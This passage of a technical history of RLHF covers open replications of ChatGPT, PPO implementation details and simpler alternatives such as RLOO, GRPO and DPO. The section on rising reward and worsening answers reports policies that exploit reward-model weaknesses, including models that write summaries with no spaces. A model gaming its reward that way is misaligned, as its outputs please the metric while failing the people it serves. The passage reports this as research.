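GopherCite has the best claim to be concurrent work. It appeared three months after WebGPT, and its six rounds of data collection and retraining would have been difficult to fit into that time. The GopherCite paper describes WebGPT as "partly concurrent" work that came out while GopherCite was being developed. But WebGPT may still have had some influence. GopherCite adopted its way of counting ties, and only the last two rounds used ELI5, a public set of Reddit questions that had also been WebGPT's main source. The choice of ELI5 could have been independent, since the dataset dates from 2019.

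Anthropic's assistant appeared about two and a half months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Anthropic's December 2021 paper shows that the company was already collecting people's choices between responses and preparing for reinforcement learning, so it did not get the plan from that announcement. The two projects ran in parallel, but they were not independent, because they shared an author, had former colleagues on both sides and exchanged drafts.

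Sparrow came five months after Anthropic's assistant and was partly a follow-up to it. Glaese and colleagues borrowed Anthropic's formula, "helpful, honest and harmless", replacing "honest" with "correct", and listed how their work went beyond Anthropic's April paper. Their substantial additions were a set of rules, web search and a training method in which Sparrow talked to itself. ChatGPT was OpenAI's follow-up to its own InstructGPT, released ten months earlier.

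The most independent parts of this work were therefore each team's additions to the shared method, such as Anthropic's weekly updates and DeepMind's exact quotations and separate rules. The lags of two and a half to five months show how quickly well-funded teams could build on a method that some of their members had helped develop. A group without those people, or without a large base model, would probably have needed longer.

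## How long did open projects take to reproduce the training behind ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but kept its code, data and weights (the values of its parameters) to itself. Outsiders therefore worked from Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT. When a project announced that it had reproduced ChatGPT, that could mean any of four things:

- an assistant that had learned only by imitation
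- working code for RLHF
- a chat model trained with RLHF, with weights that outsiders could download
- an open-weight model whose answers people liked as much as ChatGPT's

Open projects reached these targets many months apart, and the code for RLHF came before ChatGPT itself.

### Libraries from before ChatGPT

Besides TRL, programmers already had two newer libraries in November 2022. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly used automatic scores as the reward. CarperAI, a group of open-source developers, had designed trlX for RLHF on larger models.

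Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, wrote that PPO quickly becomes hard to implement and run as models grow. Their library spreads the work across many processors and can train models with 70 billion parameters or more. Models trained with it beat their baselines about as often as the models in the original works did. The paper dates from December 2023, so it describes a more mature library than the one available when ChatGPT came out.

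### Copying ChatGPT's answers

The quickest projects skipped preference training. In late February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters. By March 13, a Stanford group had released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The data cost about $500 and the training about $100.

Vicuna followed on March 30. Its developers, mostly students at Berkeley and other American universities, collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these conversations took a day and cost about $300.

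The Vicuna team then had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, and the announcement advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk pointing to a warning that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". But in the same scores, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions.

### Why human raters overstated the match

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how closely models trained to imitate ChatGPT resembled it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers from the web. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's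 or better.

Imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with right and wrong answers, from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation worked much better when the target was narrow, and training on 6,000 trivia questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised the score to 27.

The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After the most imitation training the figure was 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues show answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model to a technical question about reinforcement learning. Both have an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong. A crowd worker who lacked the expertise or time to check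 them could easily rate them as equal.

The test also helped the imitation models in other ways. The 70% figure includes ties, and the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, which is a reason to distrust Vicuna's 92% as well.

More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open projects needed better base models more than additional ChatGPT answers. However, they had tested only supervised fine-tuning, and they noted that ChatGPT's judgments might also be used for preference training.

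### Running all three stages

Meanwhile, other developers implemented all three stages of InstructGPT's training. ColossalChat, from the makers of the Colossal-AI training library, included code for supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO. Hugging Face's StackLLaMA tutorial showed how to run the same three stages on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA using the TRL library. It took its preference data from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so it needed no paid labelers. Neither project established how human judges would rate its model against ChatGPT.

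Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat* followed the published method most closely. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) aimed for a "one-to-one correspondence" with InstructGPT's three stages and offered the extra next-token training that other projects often left out. Writing the responses accounts for only about a fifth of the computation in the PPO stage, but it can take most of the time because the model produces one token after another. The team sped this up and trained a 13-billion-parameter model through all three stages in 13.6 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Their advertised price of under $300 covers only the PPO stage, on a fixed amount of text.

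Yao and colleagues carefully measured how fast DeepSpeed-Chat trains a model, but not how good the trained model is. As evidence that the training worked, they printed a conversation in which the model explains Microsoft as if to a six-year-old. DeepSpeed-Chat therefore reproduces InstructGPT's training procedure, but the paper doesn't show that it achieves the same result.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, did the expensive work of collecting human data. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies in 35 languages and ranked competing replies. Rankings from several people can conflict, and even go in circles, so the organizers merged them with a voting method that starts with the strongest majorities and drops any that would complete a circle. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released the data, which included 161,443 messages, in April.

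They also compared a 12-billion-parameter model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers. Excluding ties, participants preferred the open model 48.3% of the time. The stated margin of error, 1.3 points, just excludes an even split, but its calculation assumes that the 5,889 non-tied comparisons were independent, and people had submitted them in batches of about 20. The open model had been trained only to imitate the volunteers' replies. The project's RLHF models were still in training, so this comparison, its best-known result, was not evidence about RLHF.

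Stability AI released StableVicuna on April 28 (The Decoder, *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*) and called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. StackLLaMA had appeared earlier that month, but it was a smaller model built to answer Stack Exchange questions. To make StableVicuna, Duy Phung, a co-author of trlX, trained the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna further on OpenAssistant's conversations and about 490,000 responses from OpenAI's models, then fitted a reward model and ran PPO with trlX.

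Of the roughly half a million preference pairs available for StableVicuna's reward model, only 7,213 came from OpenAssistant. Another 160,800 came from Anthropic's published comparisons, and the rest came from Reddit votes collected at Stanford. Stability AI compared StableVicuna with other open chatbots of similar size on standard benchmarks. The comparison does not separate the effects of PPO and the extra fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning helped. The model had also learned from ChatGPT's answers before PPO began.

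### Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023, Meta released a chat model that had gone through RLHF on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 27,540 human-approved demonstrations and then on more than 1.4 million new human comparisons. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations early because the model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and focused on comparisons instead.

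Annotators chose the better of two responses and also indicated how much better it was. The reward model's loss made use of this:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

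For the first four RLHF versions of the chat model, the researchers applied best-of-n, as in WebGPT, to the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and fine-tuned the model on the winners. They also trained the smaller models on these winners. One version got worse at writing rhymes, which the researchers fixed by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds. They added PPO only after the fourth version.

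The model improved over these rounds, and eventually beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge. Human raters favored it less often. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the largest model beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and raters agreed with one another less on this comparison than on those where one model was clearly better.

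### Was Zephyr a replication?

Three months later, a Hugging Face team trained Zephyr, a chat model, without reinforcement learning or human labels (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a new open base model, on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. They then trained it with DPO on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. For each pair, they took the highest-rated answer and one of the others at random. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

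Preference training improved the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. The model scored 6.64 out of 10 with imitation alone and 7.00 after one pass of DPO. Imitating only the best answers in the preference data lowered the score to 6.19, so the model apparently learned something from seeing a worse answer next to a better one. The same pass of DPO gained 0.4 points on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about 1.2, which is too little to count as the "large increase" that Tunstall and colleagues reported. The final version, after three passes, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat at 6.86 and behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.94.

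Zephyr did without the human labels, reward model and PPO used to train ChatGPT, so it was not a replication of that training. It depended on OpenAI's models at both stages, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the examples and GPT-4 supplying the judgments. This is much what Gudibande and colleagues had suggested in May. The result shows how cheaply a team could produce a good small assistant once stronger ones existed, but it is weak evidence of how long the same team would have needed without them.

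GPT-4 also judged the responses on both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues warned that it is known to favor models trained on its output. The results therefore needed to be checked with human judges.

### When people liked an open model as much

The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. LMSYS added GPT-3.5 Turbo in May 2023, according to its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). By December 7, visitors had cast over 130,000 votes, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) turned into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The Arena uses the chess rating scale, on which a gap of 174 points corresponds to a gap of 1 in reward-model scores, or a 73% chance of winning for the higher-rated model. The last column below converts rating gaps into chances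 of winning, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Votes | Rating | Expected wins against GPT-3.5 Turbo of March 2023 (rating 1106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 2,922 | 1105 | 50% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 3,123 | 1102 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33B | 11,671 | 1093 | 48% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 8,659 | 1069 | 45% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 8,412 | 1045 | 41% |

With about 3,000 votes, a rating can easily be off by ten points, so Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat were level with the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They were also within ten points of the June version, which was rated 1112. December 7, 2023 is therefore the earliest well-supported date for parity in blind human comparison. However, the Arena opened too late to include the ChatGPT of November 2022, and the March model is only the nearest substitute.

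In Meta's own test in July, Llama 2-Chat had done about as well as ChatGPT, but visitors to the Arena, who could ask about anything, including code, clearly preferred ChatGPT. They also rated Zephyr below Llama 2-Chat, whereas GPT-4 had rated it higher.

Surprisingly, Vicuna-33B came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table and beat a model trained on over a million human comparisons, although it was fine-tuned only on conversations that users had shared. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) had introduced it on June 22 as a larger version of the original Vicuna. Perhaps imitation worked better from a larger base model, as Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted. But a confident style can mislead Arena visitors just as it can mislead crowd workers, so matching ChatGPT's rating does not prove that a model had as much knowledge.

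### Which resource was the bottleneck?

Researchers disagreed about what open projects lacked. Touvron and colleagues wrote that public base models such as BLOOM and LLaMA already matched closed ones such as GPT-3, but that open projects lacked the costly fine-tuning that developers of closed models kept secret. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the problem was the base models.

The timing mostly supports Gudibande and colleagues. RLHF code and Anthropic's comparisons were available before ChatGPT, but no convincing open assistant appeared until LLaMA came out. Alpaca followed in less than three weeks. LLaMA may have matched GPT-3, but ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which scored 70 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA behind the first Vicuna and StableVicuna scored 47, and the largest Llama 2 scored 69. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, the first open model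 to match ChatGPT in the Arena, was built on that Llama 2 model. Llama 2 was still far behind in coding, solving 30% of a set of programming problems while GPT-3.5 solved 48%.

The next obstacle was preference data, which was plentiful in public but did not transfer well. When Touvron and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's reward model on their own helpfulness comparisons, it picked the preferred response 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their own model scored 63%, and GPT-4, with no special training, scored 59%. Unlike Meta, most open projects could not pay for new comparisons. UltraFeedback removed that obstacle in October 2023 by using GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.

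Computing power was a barrier mainly because pretraining a base model takes so much of it. The largest Llama 2 model took 1.7 million processor-hours to pretrain. DeepSpeed-Chat's three stages took about 110 processor-hours for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a Zephyr training run took at most 64. Because Meta released Llama 2's weights, other projects could build on the model without repeating the pretraining.

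Know-how is harder to assess. With the open libraries, developers didn't have to write PPO themselves, and DPO let them avoid PPO altogether. Personal contact still played a part, as it had among the large laboratories. Tunstall and colleagues thanked three of DPO's inventors for sharing their insights, and several members of Tunstall's group had developed TRL. But lack of know-how can't explain much of the delay before March 2023, because Alpaca and Vicuna used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

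### The lags

Open projects had an assistant trained only by imitation three and a half months after ChatGPT's release if Alpaca counts, or after four months if the standard is Vicuna. General code for RLHF already existed when ChatGPT came out. Code for running InstructGPT's full training sequence on large models was available within five months, since Stability AI's announcement of StableVicuna listed DeepSpeed-Chat and Colossal-AI as already available. StableVicuna was a downloadable chat model trained with RLHF, so that milestone also took five months at most. Open models reached quality comparable to ChatGPT's after seven and a half months by Meta's own test, and after just over a year by blind votes in the Arena.

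These figures measure how fast people reacted to ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had described the method ten months earlier, and StableVicuna came out fifteen months after that description.

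## Why was PPO hard to reproduce, and what made it easier?

Open libraries included PPO before ChatGPT came out, but getting OpenAI's results was harder than running the code. Outsiders did not match the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 experiments until October 2023, when Hugging Face published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Reproducing OpenAI's 2020 summarization results took until March 2024. By then, other researchers were arguing that most of PPO was unnecessary for language models.

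### One PPO update

A single update on a language model goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The program compares the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's and subtracts the KL penalty.
4. A *value network* estimates how well each response was going at each point, and the program uses this to work out which tokens helped.
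5. The policy takes a small step toward the tokens that helped, and the value network learns from its errors.

In the third step, the KL penalty applies to every token, whereas the score arrives only at the end. The reward for token $t$ of response $y$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

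where $y_{<t}$ is the text of the response so far. Hugging Face gives an example with a three-token response. The policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, and the response scores 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code, the three rewards are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The last token loses about 0.10 because the policy has become more likely to write it. (The post's own arithmetic leaves out the minus sign, so as printed it would pay the policy for drifting.)

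The fourth step has to share out credit for a single score among perhaps hundreds of tokens. Let $V_t$ be the value network's prediction, just before token $t$, of all the reward still to come. The surprise at each token, and the advantage that PPO computes from the surprises, are

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

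If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a token that received no reward, the surprise is 0.3. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage relies on the value network. At 0, the advantage depends only on the next prediction, so the estimates are steady but include the network's errors. At 1, it uses the actual rewards that followed, so the estimates are correct on average but noisy.

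The last step maximizes

$$\min\big(f_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(f_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad f_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice, and that a helpful token had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. For a harmful token that also started at 10%, lowering the probability below 8% gains nothing. This *clipping* matters because PPO usually trains on the same batch several times, and without a limit the policy might change too much based on old data.

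All this requires four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network uses a lot of memory because it is often as large as the policy and has to be trained, which takes much more memory than just running a model. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured PPO's memory use on a 7-billion-parameter model. The value network and its training accounted for 46% of the memory, compared with 4% for the reward model.

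### Details in the paper, in the code and in neither

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and TRL developer Leandro von Werra wrote the Hugging Face post. They rebuilt the code behind Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper and got nearly identical learning curves on the two style tasks, cheerful and descriptive writing. Checking their work against the original was barely possible, because OpenAI's code ran on only one type of machine that they could rent, and part of its dataset had been lost or corrupted.

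Some of the details they list, including reward normalization, were already in the 2019 paper. Training a reward model depends only on the gaps between scores, so one training run may produce scores around 5 and another scores around −2. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores so that those for the original model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They also gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period in the right place. The fixed score relies on the normalization, since −1 is only a penalty if typical scores are higher.

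The summarization paper of 2020 was less explicit. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list more than 20 details they needed to reproduce it. Several concern the token a model writes to mark the end of its text. The reward model learns to give a score only at this token, and its outputs at earlier positions are meaningless and almost always negative. A summary without the token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries −1 and suspected that OpenAI had done the same, because its released model always wrote the token.

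A related problem comes from padding, the tokens that programs add to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Training ignores these tokens. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding, so training ignores the real endings too, and the model often keeps generating text because it never learned to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

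Other details appeared only in the code. OpenAI's program rescaled the rewards within each batch, a step called *whitening*. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without it. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5, the judge, chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference. The 2020 paper's formula for the reward model's starting weights also lacks a square root that the code includes.

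One difference between OpenAI's version and Hugging Face's came from the software libraries they used, so it appeared in neither the paper nor OpenAI's code. OpenAI had used TensorFlow and Hugging Face used PyTorch. Both versions used Adam, a standard algorithm that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The two libraries add the constant at different points in the calculation, so with the same settings, PyTorch takes larger steps early in training.

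| After the first two passes of training | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of updates clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

This hardly affected the final performance of the smallest GPT-2, but it caused spikes with the largest, GPT-2 XL. In one GPT-2 XL run, the KL divergence reached 17.5 when the target was 6. OpenAI's researchers probably didn't know that this mattered, since they had no reason to compare the two libraries.

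### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A wrong detail rarely makes PPO crash. More often the metrics look fine while the model gets worse, as happened when Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 system. Zheng, Dou and colleagues studied this problem in 7-billion-parameter models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a July 2023 report from Fudan University and ByteDance. With a plain version of PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss stabilized, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the answers to be better. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Response length, the KL divergence and perplexity (how improbable the policy's text is according to its own predictions) were better warning signs. Collapsed models wrote longer and more predictable responses.

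They then tested the known tricks one at a time. Normalizing and clipping the rewards delayed the collapse, but it would probably still have happened with longer training. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 prevented it. Anthropic had succeeded with a weight of only 0.001, perhaps because its main model was seven times larger and had a different reward model. A newcomer who copied Anthropic's published value could easily have failed.

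Even a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well PPO would work with it. Zheng and colleagues' reward models predicted human choices about as well after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO with the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results. Starting PPO from a base model without supervised fine-tuning also failed.

They combined the tricks that worked into a version called PPO-max. On prompts that invite harmful answers, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model it started from in 5%, and the rest were ties. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. The only direct comparison with ChatGPT used harmful prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO-max cut the English model's losses from 45% to 24%, but the models still trailed ChatGPT, so the introduction is generous in describing the results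 as comparable to ChatGPT's.

Huang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in their 2024 reproduction, in which they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters four times each. Their best model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the two larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. But two of the four 1-billion-parameter models drifted far from their starting point and learned to write summaries with no spaces between the words. Those two won less than 20% of the time, even though their total reward was higher than the others'.

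The smallest reward model was part of the problem. It agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the larger two agreed 73% and 77% of the time. This made PPO harder for groups with little money, because they would naturally debug on a small model to save, and small models were the most likely to fail for reasons other than bugs.

### What the difficulty cost

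Hugging Face's 2023 post did not attempt summarization because training was "time-consuming and brittle". A single run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 on a machine that rented for $31 an hour. The model also overfitted instead of learning to copy sentences as OpenAI's had. Huang and colleagues later succeeded, three and a half years after the original paper, using a cluster of much newer processors.

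Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google (2023) proposed a ranking loss in place of reinforcement learning in *SLiC-HF* and needed to compare it with PPO. They wrote that implementing and tuning PPO correctly was "non-trivial", so they compared their summaries with ones that OpenAI had released, even though the paper describing OpenAI's method was nearly three years old and its code was public. Lack of money doesn't explain this decision, since Google was one of the world's best-equipped AI companies. The researchers first checked that the two supervised starting points were about equally good, which makes the comparison fairer. They also had a reason to stress PPO's difficulty, because they were promoting an alternative.

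Because PPO is hard to reproduce, comparisons that include it are also less reliable. A new method may beat PPO because it is better, or because the researchers missed one of the twenty details when implementing PPO.

### Removing the value network

Between October 2023 and February 2024, three groups published methods that did without the value network. All three build on REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It treats the whole response as one action and adjusts the policy in the direction

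$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the response's reward and $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the response more likely. The *baseline* $b$ is the reward that one would expect for this prompt. Without a baseline, a policy whose responses all score between 5 and 7 would make every response it happened to sample more likely, including the bad ones. Over many samples these pushes would even out, but training would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise, and it doesn't change the average direction as long as it doesn't depend on the response being judged.

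PPO's value network is an elaborate way to estimate such a baseline for every token. The new methods estimate the baseline by sampling more responses from the policy.

ReMax, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the policy's *greedy* response $\bar y$, in which every token is the most probable one:

$$b_{\text{ReMax}} = r(x, \bar y).$$

A sampled response becomes more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, a paper from the AI company Cohere, used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). The policy writes $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

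$$b_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j).$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

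Suppose four responses to a prompt score 4, 2, 1 and 1. In RLOO, the first response's baseline is the average of 2, 1 and 1, so its advantage is 2.67. The others get 0, −1.33 and −1.33. In GRPO, the group has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. ReMax would sample only one of the four and subtract the greedy response's score. If it sampled the first response and the greedy response scored 3, the first response's advantage would be 1.

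Before the division, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by $(k-1)/k$, or three-quarters in this example. With the 64 responses per question that DeepSeek used, the factor is 98%. The division makes a bigger difference. If the four scores were 2.02, 2.00, 1.99 and 1.99, GRPO would compute the same advantages as for the original scores, although the responses are almost equally good. RLOO's would be a hundred times smaller. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to prompts where the scores barely differ as to prompts where one response scores far higher.

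| | PPO | ReMax | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public version | 2017 | October 2023 | February 2024, for language models | February 2024 |
| Source of the baseline | Trained value network | Score of the greedy response | Average of the other responses | Average of the group |
| Credit | Separate for each token | Whole response | Whole response | Whole response, in the basic version |
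| KL penalty | Part of the reward | Part of the reward | Part of the reward | Separate term in the loss |
| Clipped step | Yes | No | No | Yes |

GRPO keeps the most of PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that GRPO and RLOO differ in practice mainly in how they handle the KL penalty and clipping. Even these differences can be small. DeepSeek's researchers made only one update per batch, so they computed the ratio between identical new and old policies, and clipping had no effect.

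### Why the simpler methods worked

PPO's safeguards were designed for agents that start out acting at random, which a single bad update can ruin. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text, and at each step it gives most of the probability to a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this makes the noise in REINFORCE tolerable, and tested this by removing or adjusting parts of PPO. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The reward was highest with $\lambda$ at 1, the setting that relies least on the value network.

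Li and colleagues pointed to other differences from games. A model can write a second response quickly, whereas replaying a long game is slow. Each token also changes the text in a completely predictable way, because it is added to the end. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMax used about 46% less memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast. It also removed four settings that PPO users have to tune, and its core took six lines of code instead of more than 30.

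The evidence that these methods give *better* models than PPO is weaker. Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with those in the dataset:

| Win rate | Reddit summaries (Pythia, 6.9 billion) | Anthropic's dialogues (Pythia, 6.9 billion) | Anthropic's dialogues (LLaMA, 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
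| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO has the best results throughout, but PPO's results look suspicious. On the dialogues, the LLaMA model trained with PPO wrote responses averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, so something had probably gone wrong with it. Huang and colleagues' PPO model, built a month later from the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia for the same summarization task, won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The judges were different, so this doesn't show that it was better than RLOO. The safest reading is that RLOO gets good results with much less expertise, which is an advantage even if an expert could have done as well with PPO.

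### Did three groups have the same idea?

Ahmadian and colleagues describe ReMax as "concurrent work". ReMax had been public for four months when their paper on RLOO appeared, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether it influenced them. The GRPO and RLOO papers appeared in the same month, too close together for either group to have based its experiments on the other's paper.

None of the groups had to invent much. Ahmadian and colleagues credit the leave-one-out baseline to a 2019 paper by Kool and others, and the treatment of a whole text as one action to translation research from 2017. One of them, Julia Kreutzer, had done some of that research before leading the Heidelberg work on learned rewards. Translation researchers were using REINFORCE with human-like feedback before OpenAI applied PPO to language models. PPO became the standard because OpenAI's results were the ones other researchers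 wanted to reproduce. Once enough of them had seen how demanding PPO was, going back to REINFORCE was an obvious thing to try.

### What leaving reinforcement learning gave up

DPO and similar methods avoid PPO's problems more thoroughly because they train directly on preference pairs. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, DPO did better than PPO on dialogues and about as well on summaries, but worse than RLOO in all three settings.

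The first is that DPO usually learns *offline*, from responses collected in advance, while reinforcement learning is *online* and learns from what the current policy writes. An offline dataset can't correct mistakes that only the improved model makes. DeepSeek's researchers isolated the difference between offline and online learning with a simpler method, fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to math questions. In one version the answers all came from the starting model, and in the other they came from the model as it improved. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the online one did clearly better later, when its answers no longer resembled the starting model's.

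DPO may also capture human preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model. It has no separate reward model, but its probabilities imply a score for every response. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, and DPO's implied scores predicted human choices less accurately at all three model sizes. They suggested that a reward model can change its score easily by adjusting its last layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

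Neither finding shows which method a developer should use. DPO needs no sampling during training, but a developer can also run it online by repeatedly collecting new preference pairs. A review of the statistics of the field, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still counts PPO as an important baseline in open work, but lists the amount of computing it needs among its limitations.

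### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Tasks where a program can check the answer gave the strongest reason to return to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), centers on this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a math problem with a known solution, a correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one doesn't. Developers can generate as many attempts as their computing budget allows, without paying anyone to compare them. Online training suits this approach because a model needs to learn from its own mistakes.

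*DeepSeekMath*, an early step in this direction, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions. It still used a reward model, but one trained on automatic checks of the answers instead of human preferences. The trained model solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems. When it answered each question many times, the majority answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. Training had made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. This result comes from one small model in early 2024 and doesn't show a limit on what longer training can do.

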